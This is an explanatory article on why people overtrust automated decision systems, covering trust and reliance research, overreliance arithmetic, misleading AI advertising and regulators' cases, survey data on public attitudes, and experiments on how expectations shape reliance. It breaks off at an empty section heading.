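# Public enthusiasm for AI and overtrust in automated decision systems

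## What automated decision systems are and what it means to trust them too much

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that gives an official or employee a score or recommendation to use in making them. Welfare offices use these systems to look for fraud, banks to grant credit, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The software may apply a few rules that an official wrote down, or it may be a model that learned its own rules from past cases. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts quicker and more consistent decisions among the benefits. In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What is ADM?*, the ICO also warns that a single fault, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect large numbers of people.

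Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. An official who trusts a system too much may pass its errors on to an applicant, patient or defendant. Trusting a system too little also does harm, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a patient.

### From fixed rules to automatic decisions

A fixed rule is a condition that people set in advance and software applies. For example, a business decides which payment cards it takes, and its till accepts or refuses each card accordingly. A risk score is an estimate, as a number or a category, of how likely something is. A bank looks at a borrower's credit score before an employee decides on the mortgage. A recommendation is a proposed action, as when software reads a benefit application and advises an officer to approve or deny it. A fully automated decision is made without human involvement, as when an algorithm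 refuses an online loan application and the refusal goes out before anyone has assessed the case.

These categories overlap, because rules concern how an output is produced and full automation concerns how it is used. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working party, an EU advisory body on data protection, give the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence. Such a fine applies a fixed rule and is also fully automated.

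Regulators define automated decisions differently. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the federal rules and covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", which includes technology that produces scores and recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. UK law has a narrower scope. Its special provisions on automated decisions apply only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no person was meaningfully involved, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. Anyone tracing harm needs a broader definition than either country's, because a badly coded age limit can refuse an eligible person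 just as a bad prediction can.

Whether a system's output is a recommendation or an automated decision depends on people as much as on software. For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's limits, look at the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks do not meet this standard. If an officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the recommendations have become automated decisions, even though the software is unchanged. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with hiring tools, lets employers either involve people consistently or automate fully and apply the legal safeguards.

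### Trust and reliance

Whether an officer reads the file depends partly on what she thinks of the system. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and asked how much of it applies to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goal when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, meaning whether they accept, change or ignore the system's output.

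Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, shaped by beliefs about a system. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway. A caseworker with ten minutes for each file may have to rely on a system however little trust she would report on a questionnaire.

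People's attitudes to automation can differ widely from how much they rely on it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, found that students in a flight simulation underrated an aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82 per cent when it was really 94. They still relied on it too much, following most of its wrong instructions.

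Researchers can check a person's reliance on a system by comparing each decision to accept or reject an output with whether the output was right. They cannot check a trust score this way, because no level of accuracy corresponds to, say, a five on a seven-point scale. Trust scores also tend to reflect a person's view of the whole system, while errors occur in particular cases.

The check requires someone to know the right answer. Experimenters know it because they planted the errors. A welfare office may learn it only after an appeal, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

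This research on pilots is also difficult to apply to welfare officials, because in Lee and See's definition the person who trusts is also the person at risk. A pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot may die with the passengers. When an official trusts a faulty fraud score, the claimant bears the loss and the official usually loses nothing. The official's own goal may be to clear the day's files, and she can be right to expect the system to help her do that even if it leaves the claimant worse off.

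### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The standard terms for poor reliance on automation come from aviation and industrial control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

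Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which make up a larger share of all alarms when the problem a system looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a system flags 90 of those 100 along with 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest claims. Of the 585 flagged claims, 495 are false positives, meaning honest claims that the system wrongly flagged. The system's precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 90 divided by 585, or about 15 per cent. Staff who investigate these flags will soon learn that most are wrong, and they may start to ignore the correct ones too.

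Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the machine. This happens before any operator uses the system, and it leaves operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a clerk may rely on a system poorly partly because of a manager's earlier decision to buy it.

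Lee and See tied misuse and disuse to calibration, their term for the fit between trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. More trust is therefore not always better, since a campaign that raises confidence in a poor system makes calibration worse.

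Calibration on average is not enough, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Specificity is whether trust matches the strengths and weaknesses of particular functions and moments. A caseworker with specific trust might accept a system's wage calculations but check its inferences about who lives in a household. To form this trust, she needs information about how the system performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. Before she has used it herself, she relies on reputation and gossip.

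### Two ways to be wrong

Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, say that overreliance occurs when users start to accept incorrect outputs. Underreliance is the rejection of correct outputs, and Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*, treat these as the two forms of inappropriate reliance. Users can accept or reject an output that is either correct or incorrect, which gives four possible outcomes.

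| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Each kind of mistake has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

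Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 recommendations to approve or deny a benefit, and 20 of them are wrong. She accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance rate is 15/20, or 75 per cent. She rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, so her underreliance rate is 8/80, or 10 per cent. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. She therefore decides 77 cases correctly, 72 by accepting right recommendations and 5 by rejecting wrong ones.

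Her colleague accepts every recommendation the system makes. His underreliance rate is zero, his overreliance rate is 100 per cent, and he gets 80 cases right. His average accuracy is higher than hers, although he has caught no errors and the office would get the same decisions without him.

A reviewer improves on the system only if she catches more errors than she introduces. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and she catches 10 of them, she must reject fewer than 10 of the 80 right ones to improve accuracy. The margin narrows as systems get better. With 5 wrong outputs in 100, a reviewer who catches all five loses the whole gain by rejecting five of the other 95. An office that judges its staff by average accuracy therefore gives them a reason to stop checking the outputs, and that reason grows stronger as the system improves.

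How often a person agrees with a system also doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two reviewers each accept 80 of its recommendations. One accepts the 80 right ones, rejects the rest and gets every case right. The other accepts 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, and gets 60 cases right. Raees and Papangelis argue that neither agreement nor the accuracy of final decisions shows whether reliance was appropriate. For their review, they selected 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, of which 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so their rates of overreliance and underreliance may not apply to experienced officials.

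The two rates do not show what the person would have decided alone. The caseworker accepted 15 wrong recommendations, but she might have made six of those mistakes without any software. About 90 per cent of the reviewed experiments address this by asking participants to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. The researchers can then count how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is a closer measure of the harm the system caused. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) raise a related objection to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it suggests a lazy or credulous user, and so favours remedies such as training when the error may have other causes. An overreliance rate counts wrong acceptances regardless of their cause.

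### Acting on a false alarm, missing a silent one

People can accept a wrong output in two ways. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a fraud system flags an honest claimant, and an official stops the payments without checking the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, so the lack of a warning also counts as an output. For example, a hospital's triage software puts a seriously ill patient in the non-urgent group, and no nurse reassesses the patient.

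Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments and concluded that this bias produces both commission and omission errors when decision aids are imperfect. Omission errors are probably harder to count outside the laboratory, because a patient whom the software failed to flag may never learn that it assessed her, whereas a claimant who loses a payment receives a letter and can complain.

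### Who is vulnerable

Vulnerable groups are people more exposed to a wrong decision or less able to contest it. Poverty, disability, illness, migration status or belonging to a group that suffers discrimination can make someone vulnerable. The ICO names people in precarious financial situations, people with certain disabilities, and children, who may find a decision harder to understand or challenge and may suffer more if it is wrong. Vulnerability depends on the decision as well as the person. When a bank's software freezes an account over suspected fraud, the freeze is a nuisance for a customer with savings elsewhere but may cause one without them to miss the rent.

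The system's errors may also be spread unevenly across groups. Suppose that 80 of the caseworker's 100 applicants have regular wages and 20 have irregular earnings, and that the system is wrong about 8 people in the larger group and 12 in the smaller. It is still right for 80 per cent of applicants overall, but for 90 per cent of those with regular wages and only 40 per cent of those with irregular earnings. Trust that matches the average is too low for the larger group and far too high for the smaller one, which is the problem Lee and See's idea of specificity describes. The colleague who accepts everything gives wrong decisions to one in ten of the regular earners and three in five of the others.

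### From claim to harm

An automated decision system can cause harm through several steps, any of which the evidence may fail to support. Sellers and officials may claim more for these systems than they can do, and such claims may change how people use them. Organisations may put systems into service without adequate testing. Staff may then accept the errors, or they may reject good advice because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. The errors that get through may mainly affect people who cannot contest them. Independent assessment, by a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it, may reduce the harm.

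## What is claimed for AI and who is enthusiastic about it

A seller can quote a true figure and still mislead a buyer. The fraud system in the earlier example is wrong about most of the people it flags, but it sorts 9,495 of 10,000 claims correctly, so a brochure could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. A useless system that never flagged anyone would score 99 per cent, because fraud is rare. A welfare office cannot judge an accuracy figure unless the seller also discloses how common fraud was among the test cases and how often the system made each kind of error.

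### How companies advertise AI

Sellers can also raise expectations without citing figures. They may describe software in human terms, present its spread as inevitable, or rely on the label "AI" to suggest quality. Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, found all of these techniques in a sample of 53 promotional videos for generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code. The videos advertised 29 products and were released between August 2022 and July 2024. The researchers chose them from YouTube, partly by view count.

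The team divided the videos into 248 units and tagged each for features such as a claim, a testimonial or a demonstration. One researcher drew up 67 codes from the first 20 videos, and the team merged or dropped some of them. The same researcher then applied the revised list to the remaining videos. In the final round, the team sorted 53 codes into 37 that contributed to hype and 16 that informed the viewer. The hype codes formed six patterns, and most videos contained several of these patterns.

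| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hides how the product works, inflates its performance, leaves out risks or calls it magic |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Promises that anyone can use it and that it frees workers from dull tasks |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Announces a new era, or promotes features that are not finished |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Gives the product a human role, such as "copilot" or "partner" |
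| AI washing | 11 | Compares the product with ChatGPT, or offers AI as the answer to any task |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Warns viewers that they will fall behind without it |

The count of 50 is less damning than it looks because many videos fell into the pattern partly through omission. Zhu and colleagues treated missing information about risk and compliance as a form of mystification, and only 8 of the 53 videos made any statement about compliance or safety. The study also didn't compare the videos with advertisements for ordinary software, so it can't show that AI companies exaggerate more than other companies do. In 17 videos, the company informed viewers well by disclosing technical details, for example by showing the product at work on a realistic task. Other videos both informed and mystified viewers. One included a warning that a device was not for medical use, but in tiny print.

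Zhu and colleagues focused on designers and other creative workers and left out products aimed mainly at health care or finance. Their sample therefore covers little of the software that makes decisions about people. Hospitals and welfare offices probably hear claims about such software in sales meetings, not in YouTube videos that researchers can look up. Some of those claims have become public because a regulator challenged them.

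### Claims that regulators challenged

AI washing usually means falsely claiming that a product uses AI, or exaggerating what its AI can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case over exaggerated claims against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, about the same as a coin toss. Workado had told customers that the tool's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model could classify only academic writing effectively. The FTC finalised an order in August 2025 that bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

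Evolv sells weapons scanners for the entrances of schools and other buildings. It advertised that its AI could pick out weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The missed knife contradicts the advertising, but a school cannot work out from one stabbing how often the scanners fail.

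In the third case, Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for medical staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI model makes up. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it must explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

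A hospital could not have checked that figure itself. It would have needed to know which errors counted as severe, and whether the rate was per 100,000 summaries or some other unit. Supporting the claim would also have required a very large test. If reviewers examine *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries, they would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe errors.

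All three companies settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The cases cannot show how common exaggeration is, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. Still, buyers as different as schools and hospitals signed contracts for systems whose advertised performance the regulators later disputed.

### Enthusiastic governments and a wary public

Governments have sometimes sounded much like the advertisements. In January 2025 the UK government promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation, and in July 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Such language presents adoption as a goal in itself. It can influence which systems a public body buys, regardless of the views of the people those systems will assess.

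Most people in the United States are not enthusiastic about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys, using only those that drew their samples at random, and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the survey by Pew, a polling organisation, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, although the 2021 question described AI differently.

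The wording of a question changes the size of the gap. Quinnipiac University found a narrower one, with 55 per cent expecting AI to do more harm and 34 per cent more good. Strong feelings were also mostly negative in an Ipsos survey, with 17 per cent calling AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Those who said "too quickly" included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

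Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that nearly equal shares of people were excited and nervous about AI, and many were both. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the share who were nervous about them rose to 52 per cent.

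Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide between richer and poorer countries in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The professional services firm KPMG partly funded the work. In advanced economies 39 per cent of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57 per cent in emerging economies. Australians were the least likely to believe that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, at 30 per cent, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

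Public enthusiasm is therefore a poor explanation for overtrust in the United States, and a more plausible one in much of Asia and Latin America. But people who are pessimistic about AI can still trust a particular system too much. These surveys mostly asked about AI's effects on society, and some people may expect those effects to be bad because they think the technology is powerful. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and most of them presumably expected it to be powerful. Gillespie and colleagues found people more sceptical of AI's safety and social impact than of its technical ability. An official with those views could oppose AI in general and still assume that a fraud score is correct.

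Opinions of AI also depend on what it is used for. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, but opinion was divided on health care. None of these figures measures trust in automated benefits decisions or bail scores.

### Wary people use AI anyway

Americans have taken up AI quickly despite their misgivings. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who use it daily for personal activities rose from 14 per cent in April 2025 to 21 per cent that November, while the share who never use it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one adult in four used a chatbot every day by June 2026. In the same research, more people expected AI to affect them badly than well, and younger adults were deeply sceptical too.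 *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern the polling company Gallup has called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

People can use a chatbot and still check its answers, so use alone does not show uncritical reliance. The workplace part of Gillespie and colleagues' survey, which covered more than 32,000 employees, comes closer to measuring such reliance. Two in three of those who answered said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

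These survey responses don't give a rate of overreliance, because the survey could not establish how many of the unchecked AI answers were wrong. People may also under-report careless work or blame a tool for their own errors. The tools were mostly general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, which many employees had chosen themselves, whereas caseworkers seldom choose their fraud software.

Still, the survey suggests that people use AI they distrust partly because they feel pressure to. Half of the employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it, a fear that companies played on in eight of the 53 advertisements. Training was also scarce. According to their employees, only about half of the organisations in advanced economies that used AI offered any training in using it responsibly.

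### Lower knowledge and the sense of magic

Another possible explanation is that people who know little about AI find it more impressive. Tully, Longoni and Appel tested this in seven studies, published in 2025 as *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. AI literacy here means what a person objectively knows about AI, and receptivity means their inclination to use it. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more inclined to use it. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

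In three studies, people who knew more about AI tended to be less willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to handing in its text unchanged. Each additional correct answer went with a drop of about 0.05 points, so a student who got eight more answers right than another would be expected to score about 0.4 points lower on willingness to use the chatbot. The link is real but weak, since test scores account for about 5 per cent of the variation between students. The corresponding figure was about 10 per cent in a survey of 1,006 Americans and 0.5 per cent in another survey of 1,000 people.

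Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. When a chatbot writes a love poem without having been in love, people who don't know how a model learns patterns from text may feel awe and want to use it. Those familiar with the process may find the poem unremarkable. In the survey of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical, and this perception statistically explained part of their preference for AI over a person. Because the researchers measured the sense of magic but didn't vary it experimentally, another difference between the groups could still be responsible.

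A reanalysis has since narrowed the finding of one of the seven studies. In that study, Tully and colleagues asked 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, then averaged the answers. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) confirmed the overall link between literacy and use, but then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. After adjusting for age, income and several other characteristics, he found no statistically significant link between literacy and the use of writing assistants (*p* = .387).

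The link remained strong for the other tools. In his model, the probability that a person had never used a given tool of this kind rose from 50 per cent at very low literacy to 82 per cent at very high literacy. The probability rose only from 27 to 35 per cent for writing assistants. Less knowledgeable people were therefore more likely to have tried the less familiar products, though not necessarily to have used them heavily.

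However, the null result for writing assistants depends on the choice of adjustments. The link became significant (*p* = .010) when Inouzhe Valdes used the original researchers' set, which replaced age and income with a measure of readiness to adopt technology. He also decided to split the tools after the data were public, and his criticism applies to only one of the seven studies. The evidence suggests that the link between low literacy and use is weaker and less certain for chatbots than for other consumer AI tools.

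Two other results matter more for automated decisions. In the survey of 1,000 people, those with lower literacy scores thought AI less capable and feared it more than others did. Their interest in AI did not come from overestimating its accuracy, so being receptive to AI is not the same as overtrusting it. In the last of the seven studies, with 1,006 participants, Tully and colleagues varied the tasks. Participants with lower literacy were keener on AI only for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. For tasks that seemed to need only logic or calculation, the more knowledgeable participants were keener. Clerks probably see credit scoring and benefit calculation as tasks of the second kind. If so, the sense that AI is magical has little to do with how they treat these systems, and the staff who know most about AI may be the most willing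 to accept them.

Gillespie and colleagues' survey found more trust in AI and more use of it among people with AI training and university degrees, which seems to contradict Tully and colleagues' main finding. But Gillespie and colleagues asked people how much they knew, while Tully and colleagues tested them, so a confident person with a poor test score would count as knowledgeable only in the Gillespie survey. In emerging economies, 64 per cent of people reported knowing about AI, compared with 46 per cent in advanced ones. Tully and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries found that those with fewer AI specialists were more receptive to AI. People's confidence in their knowledge of AI may predict enthusiasm better than their actual knowledge does.

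### The case for optimism

People may also use AI because it helps them. In the 32-country survey by Ipsos, 62 per cent of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. Most employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues reported working more efficiently and making better decisions. Doctors use AI to detect some cancers faster and more accurately. These workers have tried the tools they are judging, so it would be unfair to call their optimism hype. They may overestimate the time they save, but someone unfamiliar with their work is hardly better placed to judge.

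AI's capabilities have also improved very fast. A company that promised too much in a 2023 video may have been describing what its product could do by 2026, and sceptics who judged AI by the models of 2023 have repeatedly underestimated it. Some marketing scholars, cited by Zhu and colleagues, argue that a new technology needs some hype to attract money and allies. Excessive caution can also do harm, since a hospital that rejects an accurate diagnostic tool because other companies have made false claims will miss illnesses it could have found.

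This argument is strongest for fast-improving general-purpose models and for users who can see when an answer is wrong. It applies poorly to many automated decision systems. A contractor's fraud score based on ten-year-old benefit claims does not improve when a laboratory releases a better chatbot, although both products are called AI. Even a strong model can fail on unfamiliar cases, as Workado's detector allegedly did when customers gave it ordinary web text instead of academic writing. A worker who saves an hour with a chatbot usually reads the result and bears some of the consequences if it is bad, whereas a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud score had no part in choosing the software and may never see the score.

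## How expectations change the way people use a system

Advertising can cause overreliance only if it raises people's expectations of a system and those expectations lead them to accept more of its wrong outputs. There is fairly good evidence that claims about a particular product raise expectations of it. It is less certain that higher expectations change behaviour, because researchers have rarely assigned people high or low expectations at random.

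### Pretending that AI is helping

In an AI placebo experiment, researchers tell people that AI is helping them with a task when it is not. The equipment stays the same, so any change in expectations or performance must come from the claim or from chance.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) describe mixed results from earlier experiments of this kind. In 2015 Denisova and Cairns found that merely mentioning AI made a computer game more immersive for its players. Kosch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who believed an AI was adapting a task to them rated their own performance more highly before and after the task, but did no better at it. In 2024 Kloft and colleagues did find faster reactions, and also found that describing the sham AI negatively did not lower people's expectations.

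Von Felten and colleagues ran an experiment with a computer mouse. Companies already sell "AI-assisted" mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In the experiment, 28 students each used the same ordinary office mouse in three rounds, in random order. In one round, the mouse had no supposed AI features. In another, the researchers said that machine learning would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the remaining round, they said that AI would adjust the cursor to the student's heart rate, blood oxygen and perspiration. The student rested a hand on a fake sensor during that round. The researchers also staged a minor set-up error to make the software more believable.

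The students clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances, 675 times in all. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, predicts how long such movements take from their difficulty, measured in bits:

Difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

A target 10 pixels wide and 640 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(128), or 7 bits. Someone who reaches it in 1.4 seconds has a throughput of 7 ÷ 1.4, or 5 bits per second. Researchers use throughput to compare pointing devices because it combines speed with accuracy. Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups. Afterwards, they rated the workload and how usable the mouse was.

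| Average result | No AI | Supposed predictive AI | Supposed biosensor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Expected performance rose by two points on a seven-point scale, but nothing else reliably changed. The lower usability score for the biosensor version was significant in one test (*p* = .02) but not in another that suited the data better (*p* = .10). In interviews, many students still described the supposed predictive AI as smoother or faster. None suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked about it.

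A sample of 28 could reveal only medium or large effects, so the claims may have changed performance slightly. The question about expectations was also leading, because a student who has just heard that one mouse has AI support will probably rate it higher than one without it, with little thought. More importantly for automated decisions, a mouse gives no advice, so the study couldn't test whether students would accept wrong answers. The students could also feel immediately how the cursor was moving, whereas a caseworker gets no such feedback on whether a fraud score is right.

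Two earlier experiments that von Felten and colleagues cite are closer to the caseworker's situation. In 2022, Langer and colleagues found that people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", although in some settings the AI label made it seem less fair and less trustworthy. In 2023, Leffrang and Mueller found that labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how far they followed its advice.

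### Reading about AI in general

Much promotion is about AI in general, not a particular product. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) tested whether general texts about AI raise trust. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 280 Italians online. One group read about the history of AI, another read about its performance on language and reasoning tasks, and a control group read a tiramisu recipe. Anyone who answered fewer than four of six comprehension questions correctly had to repeat this stage.

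Participants then imagined using six AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. They rated each from 1 to 7 on measures including trust and willingness to follow it. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly above the level in the group that read the tiramisu recipe (*p* = .20). Willingness to follow the systems averaged 4.5 after the text on AI's abilities and 4.3 after the recipe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The area of use mattered far more than the text. Participants trusted insurance systems most and relationship systems least. People who already had a favourable attitude to AI also trusted the systems more, whichever text they had read.

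These readers had probably heard about AI for years, so one more text may have added little. They also rated imaginary systems and had nothing to lose by trusting them. Still, the contrast with the mouse experiment suggests that a specific claim about the product in front of someone raises expectations more than general talk about AI, and vendors who sell to hospitals and welfare offices make specific claims.

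### Expecting 60 per cent and getting 20

People may expect a lot from a system even if nobody has promoted it to them. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told some participants only that an AI had attempted the same task they had. On average, these participants expected it to be right about 60 per cent of the time.

The 545 participants, all living in the United States, each tried to detect lies in five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. For each transcript, participants guessed who was genuine, so random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. They then saw the AI's guess and could keep their answer or switch. Participants earned three dollars if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

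The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that had identified the right contestant in 56 per cent of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which transcripts to show so that different advisers were right in one, two or three cases out of five. They told only about half of the participants how accurate their adviser was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
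|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants didn't know the adviser's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether the adviser was good or bad. With the worst adviser, they were about five percentage points less accurate than on their own. The changes with the middle adviser were too small to distinguish from chance.

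Bhattacharya and colleagues offer a simple model of when such expectations do harm. Let *p*ᵢ be a person's own chance of being right, *p*ₐ the AI's true accuracy and *p*ₑ the accuracy the person expects of it. Someone who doesn't know *p*ₐ will switch if *p*ₑ is greater than *p*ᵢ, and will lose by switching if *p*ₐ is less than *p*ᵢ. High expectations therefore cause a loss when

*p*ₐ < *p*ᵢ < *p*ₑ

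High expectations of AI helped or harmed participants depending on how accurate the AI adviser was. Participants who had the worst adviser and no information about it were right about 31 per cent of the time on their own. They expected the AI to be right about 60 per cent of the time, but it was right only 20 per cent of the time. The same expectation was correct for the best adviser, and following its advice raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

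The drop in switching from 22 to 14 per cent is the best evidence here that expectations affect reliance, because the researchers decided at random who learned the adviser's accuracy. But it shows only that people rely less on an adviser when they learn it is less accurate than they expected. The AI did not exceed the average expectation in any group, so the experiment could not test whether favourable claims, true or false, like those in advertising, make people switch more. Some participants also kept switching to an adviser they knew was less accurate than a random guess.

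The evidence that disclosure protected people's accuracy is weaker than it looks in the table. With the worst adviser, accuracy fell from about 31 to 26 per cent among participants who didn't know how accurate the adviser was, and stayed at about 25 per cent among those who did. The two groups ended with almost the same accuracy. The informed group happened to start lower, so it had fewer right answers to lose. Disclosure prevented a loss only if each group is compared with its own starting point.

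Among participants who didn't know the adviser's accuracy, those who expected more of the AI switched more often, even after the researchers adjusted for confidence and for how hard the transcripts seemed. But participants gave their expectations at the end, so some may have reported high ones to justify having switched. When the researchers asked additional groups beforehand, the average answer was again three out of five. Asking beforehand also changed how often people switched to the worst adviser.

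Lie detection may be an unusual case. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people's distrust of an AI grew with its certainty that someone was lying. Participants in the game-show experiment were looking for the honest contestant, which may feel less like making an accusation. An official who acts on a fraud score is accusing someone, and may hesitate because of that.

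### Trust measured before each decision

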